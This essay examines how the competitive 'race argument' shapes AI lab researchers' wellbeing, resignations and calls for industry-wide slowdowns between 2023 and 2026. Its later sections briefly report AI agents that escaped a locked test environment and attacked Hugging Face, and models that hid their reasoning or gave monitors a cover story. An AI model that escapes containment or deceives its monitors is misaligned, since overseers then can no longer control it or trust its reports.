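The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people avoid blaming themselves for things they would normally condemn. They may appeal to a worthy purpose, compare what they do with something worse, or spread the responsibility around. The race argument can be used in all three ways. In the 1990s Bandura and colleagues gave questionnaires to Italian schoolchildren and found that those who accepted more of these excuses behaved more aggressively. In 2005 Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo reported that members of execution teams at prisons in three southern American states used such justifications more than did either guards who had no part in executions or staff who comforted the families.

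The prison study can't show whether the job taught people to think that way or attracted those who already did, and the same is unclear for AI labs. Experiments on motivated reasoning can avoid this problem because researchers can assign people a side. In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked students to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same file and tried to predict what a judge would award, with a cash bonus for accuracy. The plaintiffs predicted thousands of dollars more than the defendants did. The gap was much smaller when students learned which side they were on only after reading the file.

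None of these studies involved AI researchers, and none tested a belief about the end of the world. They make it plausible that someone who joins a lab will find the case for racing stronger than they would have before joining. They can't show that the case is wrong, since a belief that serves someone's interests can still be true.

### Would they accept a slowdown that binds everyone?

One way to separate the race argument from the other motives is to see how someone responds to a slowdown that also binds their rivals. Under that argument, the only reason not to slow down is that somebody less careful would get ahead. An enforceable rule that slowed everyone equally would prevent that and give safety researchers more time, so a person moved by the race argument alone should welcome it.

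The other explanations predict different answers. People who are there for the money or the excitement should resist a rule that reduces either. Optimists should see little need for one, and people who are used to the risk, or who don't feel it, should be mildly in favour but do nothing about it. If Ng is right, companies should support the rules that hurt their competitors most.

Amodei's answer is mixed. He proposes legal limits on how fast all frontier labs can go, but in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Someone moved by the race argument would call a pause infeasible if they thought it could not bind China, but calling it undesirable goes further. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but a pause that bound them would prevent that. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, have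 nothing to do with rivals. They may be good reasons, but they mean that he isn't moved by the race argument alone. Coxon, by contrast, thinks that preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Support for a slowdown is also weaker evidence of sincere concern when it comes from the leading company. Karpf notes that Amodei called for one while Anthropic was ahead in the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. A rule that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. Support is stronger evidence when it comes from a company that is behind, or when the rule would hurt its supporter more than its rivals.

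Refusing a pacing proposal isn't proof of bad faith either, because every real proposal has faults. Zarkesh expects reasonable arguments against almost any method of pacing, and thinks Anthropic itself may struggle to separate those arguments from its competitive interests. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its models predict text. Labs normally guard these figures closely, and the figures could serve as a shared measure of progress. Zarkesh calls the publication an olive branch, but adds that OpenAI may expect to do well under a limit based on that measure. A lab that rejects one proposal can still show it is sincere by naming terms it would accept, including some that would make it give up its lead.

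## What surveys and therapists have found about wellbeing, 2023 to 2026

Jessica Taylor's breakdown is one case, and nobody has yet measured how believing the race argument affects people. The closest evidence is a small 2026 survey of people who work on very large problems, not only AI. Most respondents found their work psychologically hard, though few seemed to be clinically ill.

### The 2026 survey

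Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, ran the survey with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers that tackle global problems. That June, he discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, and the nonprofit published the transcript. About 60 to 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people quit partway. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

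Respondents chose their difficulties from a list, and the median respondent chose six. The most common was trouble switching off after work (68%), followed by impostor syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer reported loneliness (32%), depression or hopelessness (29%), relationship difficulties (28%) or fear of death (22%). About half (52%) said these problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

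Very few respondents appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Rodriguez found this surprising, given how many had thought about leaving. Greenberg answered that those two diagnoses cover only some of the ways a person can struggle. The survey may also have missed the worst cases, since severely depressed people are unlikely to volunteer for a questionnaire.

The survey behind these figures covered much more than AI, although people have since cited them as evidence about AI safety workers. Clearer Thinking advertised it on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. The invitation was open to people who worked, or used to work, on climate change, animal welfare, global health, nuclear or biological safety, or AI. Rodriguez (2026) puts the number of respondents at about 80 and describes a similar mixture of causes. The headline percentages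 combine all these causes, so some of the guilt reported may come from people who are not racing a rival, such as those who investigate factory farms.

The list probably raised some of the numbers. When respondents described their difficulties in their own words, about 13% mentioned loneliness or relationships and about 9% mentioned fear of death. More than twice as many had picked those items from the list. The surveys of AI researchers' worries about the technology had a similar gap between prompted and unprompted answers.

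### Insecure jobs or the end of the world

People who discussed the results online disagreed about what causes the strain. Some think AI safety has simply recreated the short contracts, long hours and competition for status of early academic life. They cite surveys of PhD students and postdocs by the journal Nature, a study of 302 Australian PhD students, and a meta-analysis on PhD students' mental health.

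| Difficulty | 2026 survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% had trouble | 49% of PhD students described a long-hours culture at their university |
| Impostor feelings | 60% | 42% of the Australian students had them frequently |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Depression | 29%, including hopelessness | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
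| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

Most of the rows compare different kinds of measures. Picking "anxiety" from a list is much easier than meeting a clinical threshold, and a long-hours culture is a feature of a university rather than a person. The last row is the closest match, and the academics look slightly worse in it. But with 80 respondents, chance alone could move the 45% anywhere from about 34% to 56%, so we can't tell whether the two groups differ.

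Some people attribute researchers' exhaustion to ordinary causes, such as ten-week contracts and answering messages at midnight. They also point out that it is more flattering for researchers to think they are exhausted because the fate of the world depends on them.

The other side replies that academics suffer from bad pay and a glut of PhDs, whereas AI safety is fairly well funded. On this view, if the two groups are about equally distressed, something else must be hurting people in AI safety, most likely the subject they work on.

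However, many AI safety jobs are insecure too. AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time workers, according to one 2025 estimate. Training programme organisers expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, many lasting less than six months. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts workers at one moment and the second counts places over a year, but temporary work is clearly common. Of 647 people who had done one of nine fellowships, about a fifth had done another. MATS, a well-known fellowship programme, accepted about 15% of applicants in 2024 and has since accepted 4–7%.

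The point about job insecurity is persuasive, but the two explanations overlap. A researcher who thinks AGI is three years away may leave a permanent job for a ten-week fellowship because of that belief. In that case, the belief causes stress by making the researcher's work less secure. Comparing this researcher only with academics whose jobs are equally insecure would miss that part of the belief's effect.

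Greenberg's survey can't settle the question, because respondents selected themselves and there was no comparison group. If 40% of people in these fields had trouble switching off, and they were three times as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey about psychological challenges, 67% of respondents would report the problem. That is almost exactly the figure Greenberg found. The survey could also understate the problem if the most exhausted people had no energy to reply.

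None of the published results concerns rivals or the pressure to be first. One respondent wrote that there is always more to be done, so "no amount of work registers as enough". That might reflect pressure to beat a careless lab, but people working on other causes, such as animal welfare campaigners, might say the same.

Greenberg's team could learn a little more by comparing respondents who work on AI with those who work on animals. If the race matters, the AI group should have more trouble switching off. But with forty people in each group, a difference smaller than about 22 percentage points couldn't be distinguished from chance.

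The work also makes some people feel better, but the survey was badly designed to detect this. It asked how difficult the work had been for people's mental health, with answers ranging from not at all to a lot, and a couple of respondents complained that they couldn't say it had helped. Hopelessness had been one of their biggest problems, and having something to do had relieved it. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Positive effects of EA on mental health* describes earlier community surveys in which involvement had a positive effect overall, though some people got worse. In a 2019 survey, the link between involvement and better mental health was too weak to rule out chance. The centre promotes the movement, so it has an interest in reporting a benefit, but it acknowledges that the effect may have changed as concern about existential risk grew.

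### Hours and fear inside the labs

Staff at frontier labs are much better paid than most academics, but some work very long hours. IT之家's *科技领袖宣称AI将带来四天工作制，然而员工每周还要工作90小时* (2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report, describes a former technical employee of OpenAI who worked at least 70 hours a week there before leaving in 2025. This person recalled crisis meetings, brutal performance reviews and colleagues losing their jobs without warning. People came in at weekends to catch up or to check that nothing had broken. The former employee later worked at another AI start-up, for 50 to 60 hours a week when there was no "sprint", an intense stretch before a launch.

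TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reports that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week for weeks at a time, or nearly 13 hours a day without a day off. OpenAI has urged other companies to try a four-day week at full pay, but a former employee said the company never tried one while they were there.

These accounts come from a few people who talked to reporters, so we can learn little from them about a typical week. They also don't show whether people work long hours because of the race argument, since a launch date or the fear of losing a job can be enough to keep someone at the office on a Sunday.

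Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that she was leaving because of prolonged stress and poor health. IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026) reports that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, and felt unable to keep up the pace of a start-up. The article also mentions two executives at other AI companies who stepped back because of illness. One had Lyme disease, which is an infection, and the other a chronic condition, so they are poor evidence that the race makes people ill. The article attributes the pace to the money at stake and a general belief that anyone who slows down will lose their lead, so the people racing are not necessarily motivated by safety.

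Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the BBC in September that people still at the company were frightened, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). This is one person's account of how his former colleagues feel.

Some of the best evidence that the race itself causes strain comes from outside the companies, at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that several of the institute's staff had taken leave or seen a counsellor because of psychological difficulties. Four people familiar with the matter blamed the series of intensive tests before each new generation of models and the experience of watching the technology spread and improve faster than expected.

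The labs' release dates largely set the institute's timetable, so a slower race would probably ease both pressures, even though the institute isn't competing to build AGI. But we can't say whether its staff take more sick leave than other civil servants, because we don't know how many people "several" means.

### What therapists see

Rodriguez also talked to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks, and they described a rough sequence. People often begin with a high, because it is exciting to learn something important that hardly anyone else takes seriously. Later, many fall into a constant low-grade sense of emergency. They become hypervigilant, find it hard to rest, and compulsively check news sites and X. They feel they can't slow down because so little time is left.

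After some years the stress can turn into burnout, often in cycles. One survey respondent "swung between being frantic and anxious" while working as hard as possible, and being too burnt out to do much except procrastinate. Some patients lose hope as they learn how hard the problem is.

Relationships also suffer. Friends and relatives may think the patient is alarmist or has joined a cult. Disagreements inside the field can be worse, because someone who believes frontier labs are increasing the danger may think a close friend at OpenAI is helping to end the world. Decisions about having children or saving for retirement also become much harder for people who suspect that the next few years will be the most important of their careers.

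Another psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety has published case examples, altered so that nobody can recognise the patients. In one, an engineer at an anti-ageing start-up concludes that AGI will either kill everyone or cure ageing without his help, so he quits, and then wonders whether he should floss his teeth.

In another example, a scientist at an AI lab has made AI safety his whole identity. He constantly follows the field's influencers and has a paperclip tattoo, a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI turns the world into paperclips. He lives far from the field's main centres, and his family listens politely to his worries but doesn't share them. In a third example, a student spends all his time thinking about AI safety or working on it. When he burns out, he becomes depressed because he can no longer do the one thing he cares about.

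Hypervigilance fits the race argument particularly well, because if you have to finish before a careless rival, each model it releases is bad news and you have a reason to watch for the next one. The engineer's despair, however, is unrelated to who builds AGI.

Therapists meet only people who seek help, so their cases show which problems can occur but not how common they are. A therapist who specialises in one group also has some reason to see its problems as distinctive. Still, the therapists' accounts agree well with the survey on trouble switching off, burnout and guilt.

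### A worry that survives the evidence

In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), therapists often ask an anxious patient to weigh the evidence for a worry. For example, a patient whose friend hasn't replied to a message may think the friend no longer likes them. The patient lists the evidence for and against this, usually finds that the fear goes well beyond the evidence, and feels better.

Greenberg thinks this exercise is unhelpful for someone who fears an AI catastrophe, because that person has usually thought about the evidence already and concluded that the danger is real. They may also know far more about AI than the therapist. And the exercise may give little comfort even if it corrects a large error. A patient who lowers her estimated risk of human extinction from 30% to 10% still thinks there's a one in ten chance that everyone she knows will be killed.

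The altered cases include an anxious woman whose therapist treats her fear of AGI as irrational. This makes her more anxious, because now even her therapist doesn't understand her.

But the technique may still work on other beliefs that cause the strain. The evidence for "it will be my fault if I take Sunday off" is usually much weaker than the evidence for "AI might kill everyone". Rodriguez says her guilt came partly from a sense of being special, and she eventually decided that a few more hours of work a week would not determine whether things go well. Taylor, who came to believe that solving alignment was uniquely her job, might have gained more from examining that belief than from arguing about the probability of doom. Greenberg himself appeals to evidence when he says that anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident.

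He also suggests examining what the constant checking achieves. A friend of his flies regularly but is terrified of it, and has never become less afraid. The friend studies the weather forecasts before each trip and cancels if they look doubtful, and so learns only that flying is safe for people who watch the weather.

Rodriguez objected that flying really is safe, while existential risks are a real danger. Even so, reading every news item about AI doesn't make anyone safer. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, people who check the news are only reminded of a danger they already knew about. He recommends choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest, and he reads only one general news story a day. People whose jobs require them to follow competitors closely can still decide how often to look.

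### Rest, acceptance and peer groups

Greenberg argues that rest is part of doing good work. An Olympic athlete who cared only about winning would still take days off, because training at full intensity every day leads to injury. The argument is appealing for people who feel guilty about resting, because they can accept it without caring less. But it is only an analogy, and whether it applies depends on how soon a person expects advanced AI.

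Suppose a researcher works 80 hours a week for ten weeks and then can't work for eight. She averages 44 hours over the eighteen weeks, less than a colleague who works a steady 50. But if a rival builds AGI at the end of week ten, she has put in 800 hours by then and her colleague 500. Someone who expects AGI within months can therefore agree with Greenberg about athletes and still choose the 80-hour weeks. The best reply is that forecasts in this field are unreliable. The Singularity Institute once gave 2008 or 2010 as likely dates, and anyone who had overworked to meet them would have exhausted themselves years too early.

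*Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges* (Rodriguez, Moore and Harris, 2023) is an earlier conversation with Boettcher, a clinical psychologist who mainly treats people trying to do good through their careers. She admits to struggling with the belief that any unused capacity is "a moral error". People who act on this belief put any energy they recover straight back into work, so they are always just barely all right, have nothing in reserve, and sooner or later need a longer break.

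Boettcher recommends accepting that nobody can satisfy all their values at once. Greenberg recommends accepting the danger as well, meaning that people should stop mentally fighting the fact that a catastrophe is possible. He compares this to a patient who will probably die within a year, but who can accept that and still take every useful treatment to improve the odds. Yudkowsky asked for something similar in his "Death with Dignity" post, but told readers that survival was unattainable.

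Patients sometimes resist treatment because they suspect the therapist wants them to feel no fear at all. Greenberg borrows a thought experiment from the therapist David Burns, in which a dial sets how much fear you feel. Rodriguez had argued that great fear was proportionate to the danger, but when asked where she would set the dial, she chose a level much closer to zero than her current one, though not zero.

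There is good evidence that therapy works in general. Boettcher gives an average effect size of about 0.8 compared with no treatment, so the average treated patient ends up better off than about 79% of untreated people. But she says that the type of therapy makes little difference, and that it matters more that patients trust the therapist, feel understood and expect to improve.

So there is no particular reason to think that acceptance works better than other approaches. These findings also come from therapy in general rather than from people afraid of AI, most of whom may have no clinical disorder. But they help explain why dismissing the fear backfires. A therapist doesn't have to agree with a patient about AI, but a patient who feels dismissed is less likely to trust the therapist or benefit from treatment.

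People who are losing hope may do better by acting than by reflecting. In behavioural activation, an established treatment for depression, patients plan activities they used to enjoy or find meaningful, even if they expect to get nothing out of them. Some survey respondents similarly said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem.

That relief is real, but it isn't evidence that the work makes the world safer. A frightened person who joins a frontier lab may feel much better because they have something to do, while also speeding up what they fear.

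Peer groups are a cheaper option. Rethink Wellbeing runs an eight-week online course for effective altruists, who meet in groups of five or six for 90 minutes a week. A clinical psychologist supervises the trained volunteers who lead the groups. Rethink Wellbeing says that more than 150 people took part in its first three cohorts. It reports that participants' wellbeing rose by 16%, their symptoms of depression and anxiety fell by roughly 20–30%, and 91% would recommend the course. It also claims that the improvements are comparable to those from individual therapy.

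These figures come from the provider, which based them on participants' own reports and mentions no control group. People tend to sign up for such a course when they feel particularly bad, so many would have felt better eight weeks later without it. The course also isn't specific to AI, and about a third of past participants were students.

Rethink Wellbeing also reports a gain in productivity equivalent to about eight extra working hours a week. This is an odd selling point for people whose most common complaint is that they can't stop working, though it may persuade those who feel guilty about spending time on themselves. Thirty percent of participants said they had become more committed to their work in effective altruism, which isn't always the right result for someone who has begun to doubt whether their job does any good. One participant, a PhD student in technical AI safety, said the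 course helped them make a big and frightening career decision, which the advertisement doesn't specify.

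## Staying, leaving or asking everyone to slow down, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers who felt they had to beat a careless rival kept working, quit, or tried to get everyone to slow down, and some did more than one of these. Most of the evidence comes from statements they chose to publish. The labs don't seem to disclose how many safety researchers leave each year or why, so individual cases can't show which choice was most common.

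### The 2023 pause letter

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but no leading lab paused.

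Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed a pause because he thought it would simply benefit China. He was applying the race argument, which holds that if only careful developers stop, they will fall behind careless ones. But the letter had called for a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose one if the labs wouldn't agree. On those terms nobody would gain a lead. The letter did not explain how anyone would check a Chinese data centre, so the disagreement was about whether such a pause was possible. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little.

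In September 2026, Amodei gave a different objection. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of the day could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so using them to study dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks extra time is valuable now because researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. His objection to a pause in 2023 would apply even if every lab in the world had stopped. But governments could have spent those six months working out how to verify a pause, and three years later the labs' own employees were asking governments to start that work.

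### Resignations

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence until May 2024, when he resigned after a long disagreement with the company's leaders about its priorities. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic within two weeks. According to the race argument, researchers should make this kind of move, because they stop helping a lab they consider careless and start helping a competitor they trust more.

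Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the month before because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, expecting to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would let him keep the equity, but he didn't know that when he refused, so his stated reason for leaving deserves more trust than most. He went on to found the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress.

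In June 2024 former OpenAI employees accused AI companies of retaliating against people who speak out about safety, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. If speaking out risks retaliation, some of the people who left quietly may have agreed with Kokotajlo, though others probably had no complaint.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI late in 2024, described the race as the problem. He wrote in January 2025 that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development and wondered whether humanity would last long enough for him to need retirement savings. Even if one lab wants to be responsible, he argued, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster. He wanted the labs to be candid about what regulation would stop this.

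*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports the next wave of resignations, in February 2026, when several people who built safeguards at leading labs quit publicly within a week. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in a letter that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and he was thinking of studying poetry next. His letter is often cited as a warning about AI, but it gives little evidence about fear of rivals.

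When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). He therefore did not see moving to a more careful lab, as Leike had done, as a solution. According to *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (Kanchwala, 2026), he called instead for coordination across the industry and argued that companies should not settle safety questions in private.

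### Why others stayed

Researchers had quit with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote later that month that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

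A safety researcher can reasonably agree with someone who resigns and still keep their own job. Alignment researchers need powerful models to study, and the labs don't share their strongest ones. Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design the character of its models, which is hard to do from outside. A safety researcher who leaves may also be replaced by someone who cares less about safety.

These reasons for staying hold only if the person has some influence. Leike spent more than three years at OpenAI before he gave up on changing its priorities from within. We also know less about why people stay than about why they leave, because those who stay don't have to explain their decision publicly. Those who do explain it have probably thought about it more than the average employee.

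### Asking for a limit on everyone

In July 2026 lab employees published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. All 1,134 people who had signed by the end of the first day, including Amodei, worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start his own lab.

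The letter followed an alarming few months. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic revealed in April that an unreleased model could find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause. On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a locked test environment.

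The signatories wanted the government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so signing committed nobody to working more slowly. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". It was also fairly safe for employees to sign a letter their employer supported. The letter is therefore better evidence that lab staff wanted the option of slowing down than that they were ready to use it.

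Even so, the letter answers the race argument in a way that a resignation doesn't. Suppose a careless winner has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careful winner has a 20% chance, and the careful side has a 40% chance of winning. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 50%, or 38%. If a researcher at the careful lab resigns and lowers its chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point, the risk rises by 0.03 percentage points, so anyone who accepts the race argument will conclude that she should have stayed.

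If a rule slowed every lab equally, and safety researchers used the time to cut both risks by a tenth, to 45% and 18%, the overall risk would fall to 34.2%. That reduction of 3.8 points is more than a hundred times the effect of the resignation, and the labs would keep their relative positions. Someone who accepts the race argument could then object only that nobody could enforce the rule.

A resignation can also help bring about such a rule. With these invented numbers, the researcher's departure would be worth it if it raised the chance of the rule by about 0.8 of a percentage point. Most resignations surely raise it by much less, because hardly anyone hears about them. Coxon's may be an exception. Public attention to AI risk surged after his post and grew further when the heads of the labs called for a slowdown, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the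 Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

### The September call

The labs' leaders were already moving toward asking for a slowdown. The day after Coxon's post, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described that company's appeal for one. Three days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so the evaluators could check whether the lab kept its promises. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the others. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

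Leaders of three rival labs backed him within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. Berkowitz writes that Musk's support shocked AI commentators. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, contrary to Berkowitz's claim that he had pointedly not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

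Endorsing an essay requires little sacrifice. But Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Such a delay costs investors something, though a company can have several reasons for it. Anthropic went public in autumn 2026.

Amodei still uses the race argument to limit how far he would slow down. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects that hadn't slowed would otherwise pull ahead. He thought that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger, but in November he put the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. On those figures, democracies can gain a year at most by themselves, and more only if their lead grows or China slows down too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he supports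 three bills on AI chips. Tighter controls on chips might lengthen the lead.

On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Voluntary promises only partly solve the problem, because a lab that suspects the others of cheating still has the same reason to hurry.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

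Two days later The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company's first statement accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports the fuller accounts both sides gave on 9 October. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it didn't specify what the three had done. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator it had brought in to investigate the July hacking incident, and said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with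 other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers say in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company may fairly dismiss people who leak its secrets, but it may also call information secret because it's embarrassing. The dispute shows why it's hard to slow the race by staying at a lab. Labs can only coordinate if their staff tell outsiders some of what goes on inside, and a racing company has good commercial reasons to forbid that. The three also feared that OpenAI's statements about them had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

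### Models that staff don't want to release

On 24 November Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or gave human monitors a cover story. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely, and several feared that executives would put profit first.

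Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, but they were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. We therefore can't tell from the story how common the worry is. Neither company denied the main point in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might slow down or hold back.

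The people in this story fear their own lab's system, so they have less reason to want the lab to finish first, even if they think a rival would do worse.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future models inside the company. That would protect the public from misuse, but the models would still contribute to the race, because a lab can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

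### The six-week delay

Amodei addressed this internal use on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law under which a lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block training or release when the danger was too great.

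He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader of the post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

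This is better evidence of sincerity than the September essay, because the company makes the sacrifice whether or not anyone follows. It also partly meets a challenge from David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology and in September dared the labs to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by big companies to get rules that suit them.

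The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, estimated that Anthropic's delay of one training run would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), who reports the figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research is continuing.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research. Lifland expects this to do more if the company keeps it up while AI is rapidly improving AI, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months.

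These numbers all come from the group's own model, and Lifland stresses that the longer estimates have wide ranges. The numbers also don't measure everything the delay was for. Six weeks of security work could matter a great deal if it stops a rival from stealing the weights and catching up overnight, but the delay itself does almost nothing to slow the race.

Anthropic's record on promises to stop is also mixed. *'They're playing with our lives'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company had removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. In June it asked for a way to coordinate a pause, and in November its chief executive called pausing infeasible and undesirable. These positions are compatible if the mechanism is for later use. Still, because Anthropic has dropped a written commitment to stop, believing that it would stop requires a good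 deal of trust.

### Too much, or far too little

VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture" and argued that big labs could absorb the fixed costs of such rules while small companies could not. He had earlier told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He would rather discipline companies through product liability than make them seek approval, according to Constantin (*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

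The point about costs is reasonable. A law that made every business assess a small custom model as though it were a frontier system would favour the largest companies. Lawmakers could largely avoid this by applying the law only to the most capable models, though a start-up trying to become a frontier lab would still bear the cost. It would also be odd for a market leader that cares only about its lead to want the waiting period, because it falls hardest on whoever has the strongest new model. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that companies should face liability in addition to regulation. Liability makes a company pay after the harm, and nobody could collect damages for human extinction.

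A rule can benefit Anthropic and still be a good rule, so the accusation of regulatory capture doesn't settle whether it should pass. The accusation does bear on motives, and the labs' statements are only partial evidence of those. Several lab leaders have now said they want limits that bind everyone, as someone motivated by the race argument should, but none of them has yet had to obey such a limit or give up a lead because of one.

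Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead a "Race to the Top" on safety, and so encourages its competitors to join both races. Amodei concedes that a lab can also set an example from second place, though less powerfully. That weakens the case for staying in front, unless the added influence justifies moving faster.

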